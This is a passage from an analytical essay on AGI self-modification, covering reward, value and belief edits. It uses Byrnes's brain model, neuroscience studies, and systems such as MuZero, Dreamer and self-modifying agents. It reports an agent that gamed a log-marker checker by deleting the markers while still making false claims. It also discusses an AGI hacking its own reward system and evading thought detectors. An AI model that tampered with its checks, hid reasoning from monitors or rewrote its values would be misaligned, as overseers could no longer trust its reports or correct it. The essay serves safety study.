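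An agent that foresaw the whole series would refuse the first cut. But the cuts might come months apart, each for a sensible reason such as saving power, so to foresee them all the agent would have to predict edits it had not yet thought of. It would be more cautious if some cries took more effort than others, because then even the first cut would change its behavior.

### Edits to beliefs

An AGI that forecasts well and wants to keep its values can still accept a mistaken change to its world model. Suppose 20 of the next 100 cries will come from a new wing, and a consultant says the figures there are lifelike dolls. If he is right, ignoring the cries saves 20 × 2 = 40 units of effort. If the figures are people, ignoring them causes a loss of 20 × 6 = 120. An AGI that believes him expects to gain 40, so it stops classing the figures as persons. It has looked ahead and judged the result by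 its present values. As far as it can tell, it has corrected an error and can now spend more time on the real residents.

The agent would refuse to delete a belief it still held. If it were sure that people felt pain, for example, it would expect to neglect them after the edit. The risk comes when something first makes it doubt the belief, such as a persuasive consultant or an ontological crisis, because wanting to relieve pain doesn't help it work out who feels pain.

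The same openness makes such a change easier to reverse. If someone lowered p from 0.8 to 0.1, the AGI would still want people's pain to ease, so it would be glad to see records showing that four in five of its attempts had worked. An AGI with k or w at 0 could believe the same records and still have no reason to help.

### How the edit is described

In Byrnes's model, the assessors score the thought in the AGI's mind. The cancer AGI rejected reprogramming because its thought included the whole chain of events, from the programmer's laptop to cancer going uncured. If it had thought only, "She's installing the monthly update," that thought might have scored well.

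An AGI could describe the k edit as "I'll let people suffer" or as "I'll stop dropping my mop every time I hear a noise." Both descriptions are true, and a perfectly rational agent would reach the same verdict from either. Byrnes warns that the value function is least reliable when an idea is new, because it estimates the idea's value by matching parts of it to older thoughts whose results the agent has experienced. An AGI that has never edited itself has no experience of the results, so the wording may affect its verdict a good deal. It could guard against this by imagining a particular resident crying out the day after the edit, but it would think to do so only if it already suspected a problem.

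An AGI's past behavior may not show which edits it would refuse. Two AGIs could behave identically until someone offered them an edit that would make them better liars. One that had learned to dislike lying would refuse the edit, while one that had only learned to dislike getting caught might welcome it.

### Wanting to want something else

The AGI could judge its values by what they would lead it to do, but it could also like or dislike having them. Byrnes gives the example of an AGI whose designers want it to obey the law. Its feelings about obeying the law can conflict with its feelings about valuing the law.

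If an AGI likes obeying the law but dislikes that it values doing so, it has a motive to remove its own respect for the law, and its designers would want to prevent this. It might hack into itself or, failing that, steer credit assignment by choosing its thoughts carefully. If it dislikes obeying the law but wishes it valued the law, it has a motive to make itself value the law, and its designers would want to allow this. In principle, an AGI could have preferences of even higher order, such as hating that it values its own hatred of something.

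Suppose the small agent admires tough-minded managers and imagines their approval each time it ignores a cry. If each imagined approval is worth 7, ignoring 100 cries is worth 700, more than the 600 it gets from helping, so it sets k to 0. It foresees the result correctly and judges it by its present values, yet it gives up its compassion. This is consistent with Everitt and colleagues' theorem. If the agent's original utility function counts imagined approval as well as relief, ignoring the cries is the best policy by that function.

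In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes argues that such conflicts need a special cause. Normally an agent that likes something also comes to like wanting it, because wanting it helps to bring it about. The two preferences can conflict if the wanting has some other effect, for example if other people can read the agent's mind or if its own reward system responds to its thoughts.

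He thinks the human reward system does respond this way, through Approval Reward, the pleasure of imagining that people you admire approve of you. Someone may crave candy and wish they didn't, or hate homework and wish they liked it. On his account, such wishes come mostly from pride and shame, and people endorse roughly the desires that would impress their friends and idols.

This would also explain why most people don't try very hard to keep their values fixed. If your friends admire people who grow and change their minds, you will want to be someone whose values change. An AGI without Approval Reward would have no such motive. Byrnes expects it to guard its goals, and to change little after reflecting on them, except perhaps to pursue them more effectively. With Approval Reward, an AGI might change even more than people do, because it could edit the desires it was ashamed of. The drive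 that he hopes would help make an AGI considerate could therefore also make its other values less stable.

Pride and shame can't explain every case. A smoker alone on an island might want to lose the craving simply because smoking makes him cough. Byrnes allows for exceptions and could describe this one as a conflict between two ordinary desires, for a cigarette and for healthy lungs. But then an AGI without pride could have a similar conflict. If hearing a cry temporarily raised k so much that the AGI abandoned urgent work elsewhere, it might decide in a quiet moment to limit k. Byrnes's account of human conflicts also rests largely on everyday examples, so we can only guess how many of them come from pride.

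### Evidence from language models

No experiment has offered a brain-like AGI the chance to edit itself, but researchers have asked language models about their preferences. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, August 2024) reported tests of several OpenAI models, mainly GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The researchers were interested in reflective stability, meaning whether an AI system would keep a given property if it could choose to modify itself.

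Lucassen and colleagues used Dominion, a game in which players choose cards to add to their decks. They showed a model six cards, two at a time, and asked which of each pair it would rather have. Sometimes the model's preferences formed a circle: it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a weakness, because someone could repeatedly charge the model a small fee to swap one card for another until it had its original card back. The researchers then asked whether the model wanted to keep the circle or remove it. Across 50 random sets of cards, GPT-4 had far fewer circles than GPT-3.5-turbo. It also chose to remove them every time, under all six wordings of the question, which GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

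Another test used quadratic equations that the models couldn't solve by factoring. The researchers told each model to try factoring first, and looked at when it switched to the general formula. They also interrupted its work at various points to ask whether it should switch. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. In a third test, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o had to find the best of three slot machines. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but none of the three GPT-4 versions was consistently better than the others.

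Lucassen and colleagues worry that a model that gets better at reconsidering failed plans may also start reconsidering its highest goals, and drop any that don't hold up. Omohundro's argument suggests instead that agents would keep their goals. The card experiment doesn't show which is right, because removing a circle helps a player win, so a model that cared only about winning would do it too. The model also only answered questions, which changed nothing in it.

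The researchers call their results very preliminary. In the equation test, different wordings of the question gave quite different answers, and they had to choose one arbitrarily. They think GPT-4's more consistent preferences could mean that more capable models are approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them, or that such models are on the way to resisting correction. In 2024, neither GPT-3.5-turbo nor GPT-4 seemed to resist being shut down. OpenAI has since released several generations of newer models, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

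## How separable the parts are in brains and in AI systems

The small agent stores r, k, w and p as four separate numbers, so an engineer who can read its memory can always tell which one has changed. In a brain, or in an AI system built to win games or write text, one physical change may alter several of these quantities at once, and then there may be no single answer to which part changed.

### The case for a division in the brain

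In the 1920s, the physiologist Philip Bard made cuts through the brains of cats. If a cut disconnected the forebrain but left the hypothalamus joined to the structures behind it, the cats hissed and struck out with their paws without provocation. If he cut behind the hypothalamus, they did neither. *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression*, a 2014 review, concludes that this rage needs an intact hypothalamus. It evidently doesn't need the cortex, which supports Byrnes's view that the steering subsystem can produce some social behavior by itself. Later attempts to find the exact spot gave conflicting results, with damage to the middle of the hypothalamus making animals less aggressive in some experiments and more aggressive in others.

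The hypothalamus also seems to contain drives for friendlier behavior. Researchers already knew of neurons there that control hunger, thirst and sleep, and *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025) describes a circuit in mice for the need for company. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes notes that rodent studies have found small groups of hypothalamic cells for parenting and sociability as successfully as for aggression. *Balancing acts* (2026) argues that the lateral hypothalamus is well placed to choose between eating, staying safe and seeking company. In the small agent, k plays this role. But researchers know far less about how the hypothalamic circuits work together than about each one alone.

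People can sometimes change a reward without changing much else. For example, someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects, but they still know what opioids are and where to buy them. Byrnes describes taking naltrexone as more or less editing one's own reward function to agree with one's learned values.

It is harder to show that the cortex and striatum start out with nothing useful in them. If they do, anything useful that a newborn does must come from the hypothalamus and brainstem. In 2023 Blumberg and Adolph argued that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. But Byrnes is wary of newborn experiments in general. For example, two respected books report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, but flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns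 stick out their tongues. And a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn from.

Another argument is that any circuit receiving signals from randomly wired cells has to learn what those signals mean. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in a huge number of combinations. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it can hardly specify every connection, and Byrnes thinks the fine wiring is random. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the equivalent wiring. This is a good argument for the cerebellum and for the parts of the cortex and hippocampus that have such cells, but it has little bearing on the striatum.

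Byrnes is confident that the cortex learns from scratch mainly because he has spent years trying to explain all sorts of facts about the brain on that assumption and hasn't gotten stuck. Other people have less reason to find this convincing.

### Learning inside the hypothalamus

Experience can rewire the hypothalamus, so it holds more than fixed rules. *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP* (Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues, 2020) showed that winning fights rewires it in male mice. The researchers put an intruder into the cage of each of 138 mice on five consecutive days. Most of the residents became more aggressive, and they were still more aggressive in tests up to three months later. The fights had strengthened a connection from the region of the amygdala to the hypothalamic neurons that trigger attacks. Artificially strengthening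 this connection with light increased the effect of the fights, and weakening it reduced the effect. About a quarter of the mice never became aggressive. These mice had less testosterone, and giving them more produced both the change in the connection and the change in behavior.

Byrnes cites this experiment himself. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he treats the connection as a variable that a fixed rule uses, as it might use hunger. This variable counts the fights a mouse has won. He suggests two ways to tell such variables from real learning. A learning algorithm may adjust millions of numbers rather than one, and it would probably work better if it were bigger, while it's hard to say what a bigger fight counter would be. His other examples are a circuit that raises a rat's appetite for salt after repeated shortages, and one in the midbrain that keeps vision, hearing and eye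 movements lined up, perhaps with about eight adjustable numbers. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also says that the steering subsystem can rewire itself to some extent, but far less than the cortex can.

On this reading, winning fights changes something like k, the weight on a drive, but not the rule that sets k. An AGI with a similar rule could make itself more aggressive by picking fights it expected to win, which would change its social drives without any editing.

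Other results are harder to describe as a counter. *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex* (2017) recorded the same kind of hypothalamic neurons in male mice as they met other mice. In experienced males, one set of neurons responded to males and a clearly different set to females. In inexperienced males, the two sets overlapped and separated gradually as the mice gained experience. The sets didn't separate in mice that could sniff the others but not mount or attack them. Half an hour of sexual experience with a female was enough to separate the sets and to make the mouse attack a male the next day.

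The neurons that distinguish a mate from a rival therefore seem to depend on experience, even though they are in the region that is supposed to hold the fixed rules. But the recordings only show where the difference appears, and the learning might have happened upstream. Half an hour is also very little training for an algorithm that starts from nothing, so the experience may have triggered a genetically programmed change.

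*Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, a 2017 review, describes mice that learned to poke their noses into a hole for the chance to attack another mouse. At first the attack neurons hardly responded to the poking, but after training they became active before, during and after each poke. No gene could have linked poking a hole with fighting. Byrnes's model can easily accommodate this result, though, because its thought assessors constantly send learned predictions to the steering subsystem.

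Experience also changes how male mice treat the young. *Synaptic plasticity in the medial preoptic area of male mice* traces a switch in their behavior after mating to several stages of change in a pathway through the hypothalamus. The journal eLife judged the findings convincing but asked for clearer statistics. According to *Sensory input, sex and function shape hypothalamic cell type development* (2025), when cells in the same area mature depends partly on whether a mouse can sense other animals' chemical signals. Kaplan, one of the researchers, told Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology that it isn't clear whether the changes in the cells cause the changes in behavior or the other way round.

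Work on fear in rats may fit Byrnes's view least well. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2021), in *Past experience shapes the neural circuits recruited for future learning*, studied a group of neurons in the lateral hypothalamus that normally encode rewards. These neurons played no part in fear learning in inexperienced rats, but became important for it in rats that had already learned about rewards. Hoang and Sharpe (2021) propose that the lateral hypothalamus biases learning towards the cues that best predict reward and away from more distant information.

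A steering subsystem is supposed to influence what the rest of the brain learns, so the hypothalamus's influence on learning is no surprise. But earlier learning changed which kinds of learning the hypothalamus took part in, which is a problem for Byrnes's claim that the rules are fixed. He could call this one more variable, but if he can say that about every such discovery, his claim doesn't rule out much.

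He allows for exceptions. For example, he isn't sure where the brain stores an animal's aversion to a food that made it sick, but guesses that it may be the brainstem or the hypothalamus. If so, Dickinson and Adams's rats, which stopped eating pellets after injections that caused nausea, learned their dislike in a part of the brain that his account generally treats as not learning.

### Innate structure in the cortex

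Byrnes uses "learning from scratch" to mean only that the cortex produces nothing useful before it has learned. He accepts that genes specify its learning algorithms, its large-scale wiring, how fast each area learns, and the periods in childhood when it learns best. His claim would hold even if the cortex had 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places.

Pinker, other evolutionary psychologists and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum disagree. Others compare the cortex to a neural network that evolution has already trained. Byrnes replies that every part of the cortex seems to run roughly the same algorithm. Adults use different parts for vision, language and planning, but a single learning algorithm could produce this division if each part received different inputs. The six-layered cortex also changes gradually into the older three-layered kind, which would be odd if the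 two ran unrelated algorithms, since nothing halfway between them would work. Infants also sometimes recover fully from brain damage. However, neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is, and this argument won't persuade those who think its areas differ deeply.

The inborn settings of a learning algorithm are hard to classify as reward code, learned values or world model. If the AGI in the nursing home reduced the rate at which it learned from experiences with strangers, its rewards, values and beliefs would be the same on the first day as before, but it would never come to care about anyone new.

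Constructionist theories of emotion also challenge the division. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain builds each emotion from general bodily feelings and learned concepts, and has no dedicated circuit for anger or fear. On her view, Bard's cats performed defensive actions, which is different from being angry. Byrnes can agree with much of this, since the circuits in *Two subsystems* needn't match English words for feelings, but he still thinks some of those circuits are specifically social. If the brain instead constructs compassion from general pleasure and arousal, an AGI built the same way would have no rule about other people to delete. To become less compassionate, it would have to dull its feelings about everything or change its concept of a person who needs help.

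### MuZero and Dreamer

Programmers decide which parts a model-based reinforcement learner has, so such systems ought to be easier to take apart than brains. A well-known one is MuZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2019. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being told the rules. It has three learned functions:

s₀ = h(observations)

(r̂ₜ, sₜ) = g(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

(πₜ, vₜ) = f(sₜ)

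The first, h, turns what MuZero has observed into a hidden state, s₀, which is a long list of numbers. The second, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, aₜ, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward, r̂ₜ. The third, f, takes a hidden state and returns a policy, πₜ, which suggests promising actions, and a value, vₜ, which estimates the rewards still to come. MuZero searches through possible sequences of actions. If it looks five moves ahead, it scores a sequence as

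r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + γ²r̂₃ + γ³r̂₄ + γ⁴r̂₅ + γ⁵v₅

The game's real rewards don't appear in this formula; they only train the predictions. An AGI could therefore edit its reward predictor, as well as its reward code and its value function.

Suppose the nursing-home AGI scores a plan by adding the rewards it predicts over the next five moves to v₅, its estimate of the value of what follows. It can reach a crying resident within five moves, so the resident's relief counts as a predicted reward. If it orders a better painkiller that will arrive next month, the relief is too far off for the search and counts only through v₅. An AGI that set its predicted rewards for relief to zero would stop answering cries but would still order the painkiller. If it removed relief from its value estimates instead, it would answer cries but not order the painkiller. Both edits could wear off, as the edit to w did, if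 the code kept rewarding relief and the AGI kept learning from those rewards.

Byrnes points out that if MuZero's reward were always 0, it would produce random outputs forever and would never start fighting for justice. This applies to a system that hasn't learned anything yet. A system that had already learned to care about relief would keep seeking it for a while after its reward was set to 0, because its predictions of reward would take time to fall.

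MuZero's predicted rewards, values and policies all depend on the same hidden state. If an edit to h gave a crying stranger the same hidden state as a creaking door, the predicted reward, the value and the suggested actions would all change. The small agent could stop classing strangers as persons and still keep w at 10. MuZero has no separate record, like w, of how much relief is worth, so its care would survive only for hidden states that the edit didn't affect.

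The reward also affects what the world model learns. MuZero's hidden state only has to help predict rewards, values and policies, so it needn't describe everything the system sees. If the code stopped rewarding the relief of pain, nothing in this training would preserve the difference between a person in pain and a comfortable one, unless that difference mattered for some other reward. Editing the reward code could therefore gradually change the world model. If it did, anyone who restored the old reward would have to wait for the AGI to relearn what pain looks like.

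The Dreamer systems, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed, keep the parts further apart. DreamerV3, introduced in 2023, trains its world model to reconstruct its observations as well as predict reward. Its policy and value function are separate networks that read the world model's state, and their errors don't change the world model. A concept of pain could therefore survive for some time after it stopped mattering for reward. DreamerV3 learns to act mostly by practicing in imagined sequences, where its reward predictor supplies the rewards.

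Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of other players, without practicing in the game. While it improves its policy in imagination, the learned predictor supplies all the reward. If somebody tampered with the predictor at that stage, no real reward would correct it, so the predictor has the role that Byrnes gives to the reward code. But Dreamer 4's designers arranged its network so that the task it is pursuing can't influence its predictions about the world except through its actions, so separating an agent's goals from its predictions can evidently be a design decision.

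### Language models as a contrast

A chatbot normally receives no reward while people use it. Its developers first train it to predict text, then reward some of its answers, using either a second model that has learned what people prefer or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. After training, they could delete the reward code and the chatbot would behave as before. Its knowledge and dispositions would remain, but they share the same weights, which may be why factual edits to Llama 3 8B also seemed to shift its ethics.

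Some models contain signals that resemble values. Llama 3 70B was trained only to predict text, but Demircan and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can solve simple reinforcement learning problems described in its prompt. Some of its internal features closely follow the temporal-difference error as it solves them, and interfering with these features changed its estimates of how good each choice was. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small group of units that track how likely the model is to solve a problem, and others that respond when the result is better or worse than expected.

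These signals don't show that a language model has something like w. An estimate that an answer is probably right may be only a prediction, like the small agent's p, just as a weather forecaster can estimate the chance of rain without wanting rain. To find something like w, researchers would have to show that the signal makes the model pursue one outcome over another across many tasks.

Researchers can also change a model's traits while it runs. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when it displayed a trait, such as flattery, with its activity when it didn't. The average difference gives a direction, d, in the space of possible activity. They then changed the activity, x, to

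x′ = x + m·d

where m sets the strength. A positive m makes the model flatter people more and a negative m makes it flatter them less. This resembles the k edit, because it works immediately and stops as soon as m returns to 0. But the activity that carries flattery also carries everything else the model is working on, and strong steering made the models worse at general knowledge questions. In the small agent, k could go to zero without making the agent any less informed.

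Byrnes thinks we can learn little about brain-like AGI from language models. In *The technical alignment problem*, he calls the two "profoundly different algorithm classes". In his view, language models get most of their abilities by imitation, which turns observations directly into behavior. A model that has read many scenes of nurses comforting patients will write something comforting when a similar scene comes up, whereas a person who has watched the same scenes still has to want to comfort somebody. Kindness in a language model therefore doesn't require a drive to be kind, and a brain-like AGI couldn't acquire kindness through this kind of imitation.

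Others are more hopeful, arguing that chatbots follow instructions sensibly because they understand what people mean, and that an AGI would understand people even better. Byrnes replies that an AGI could understand its makers perfectly and still want something else, as the kitchen robot might.

A stronger objection is that the two classes may be converging. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, without first being trained on worked examples. It still started from a model trained to predict human text. Byrnes accepts that his concerns about reinforcement learners would also apply to future language models if most of their competence came from reinforcement learning. The disagreement is then partly about how much of a model's competence comes from reinforcement learning, and the answer could differ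 between models.

### Systems that already modify themselves

Several existing AI systems change themselves, but none has a separately stored social drive to edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, a coding agent rewrites the program around its language model, including its tools for editing files and its procedure for checking solutions, but the model's weights stay the same. The system tests each new version on coding problems and keeps an archive of versions for later ones to build on. The agents' success rate on one set of programming problems rose from 20% to 50%.

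In one experiment, researchers wanted to stop agents from claiming to have run tools they had never run, so they scored the agents with a program that looked for certain markers in their logs. The agents weren't supposed to change how they were scored, but one got a perfect score by removing the markers. The scoring code and the language model were unchanged, and the agent still made false claims. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, it had tampered with the input to the reward function.

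*Hyperagents* (2026), a successor, makes the procedure for improving the agent editable too. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor, changes the search so that it chooses which versions to build on by how well their descendants perform, because a version that scores well now may not lead to better ones.

SEAL, a method from researchers at MIT, has a model update its own weights. The model reads a passage, writes training material about it, and trains on what it wrote. It receives a reward if it then answers questions better. Its accuracy on questions about passages it could no longer see rose from about 33% to 47%, but repeated updates made it forget some of what it had learned earlier. SEAL is meant to edit knowledge, but it changes weights that also hold the model's dispositions.

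In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a group mainly at Meta had a model grade its own answers and then trained it on the grades. The same weights produced the answers and the grades, so every update could change what the model did and what it would reward next. Here the r edit and the w edit are physically the same. An engineer could compare the model's answers and grades before and after an update, but could not undo the change in its grading by restoring a separate piece of code.

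### Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

In Byrnes's model, the thought assessors let reward depend on what an agent is thinking. He calls such rewards "non-behaviorist", because behaviorist psychology, roughly speaking, studied behavior and ignored thoughts. Almost all published reinforcement learning uses behaviorist rewards, such as a reward for winning at chess, and its standard mathematics doesn't include any other kind.

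Curiosity is an example of a non-behaviorist reward. Some programs reward an agent for events that its world model predicted badly, so that it will explore. If somebody improved the agent's world model, the agent would receive less reward for the same events, even though the reward code hadn't changed.

Byrnes thinks that a safe brain-like AGI would need non-behaviorist rewards, because a rule that punishes only visible lies can't distinguish lying from getting caught. A rule that responded to the thought of deceiving somebody could make that distinction, but it would have to read learned content, so editing that content would also change the reward.

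Suppose the small agent's code issues a reward of 10·e, where e is a thought assessor's reading, from 0 to 1, of how much somebody's pain has eased. When helping works, e is 1 and the reward is 10, as before. Now the AGI edits the assessor so that e is only 0.2. The code issues 2 instead of 10, and after n experiences of relief

w = 2 + 8 × 0.9ⁿ

After 26 experiences, helping is worth 0.01. After the 27th it is worth −0.03, and the agent stops helping. If an engineer compared the reward code with a saved copy, the two would match exactly, but nobody could tell this change from an edit that cut r to 2 from the agent's behavior alone.

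The edit might also undo itself, depending on what trains the assessor. In Byrnes's account of human compassion, the assessors learn from the observer's own feelings. An AGI with this design would start to underestimate its own relief too, for example when somebody repaired its damaged arm. Each repair would raise e again, and with it the reward for other people's relief. The edit would persist in an AGI that was never damaged.

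More accurate assessors aren't always safer, either. If an AGI learns that hacking into its own steering subsystem would bring a huge reward, its value function gets better at predicting reward. By Byrnes's definition, this update improves inner alignment, but he would still want to prevent it. He suggests judging an update by whether it brings the AGI's motives closer to what the designer intended, whichever part it changes.

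Ordinary training could also cause trouble, even without edits to the assessor. Byrnes expects many plans for rewarding thoughts to fail. He cites a warning from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if developers penalize an AGI whenever a detector finds a bad thought, they train it partly to have fewer bad thoughts and partly to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.
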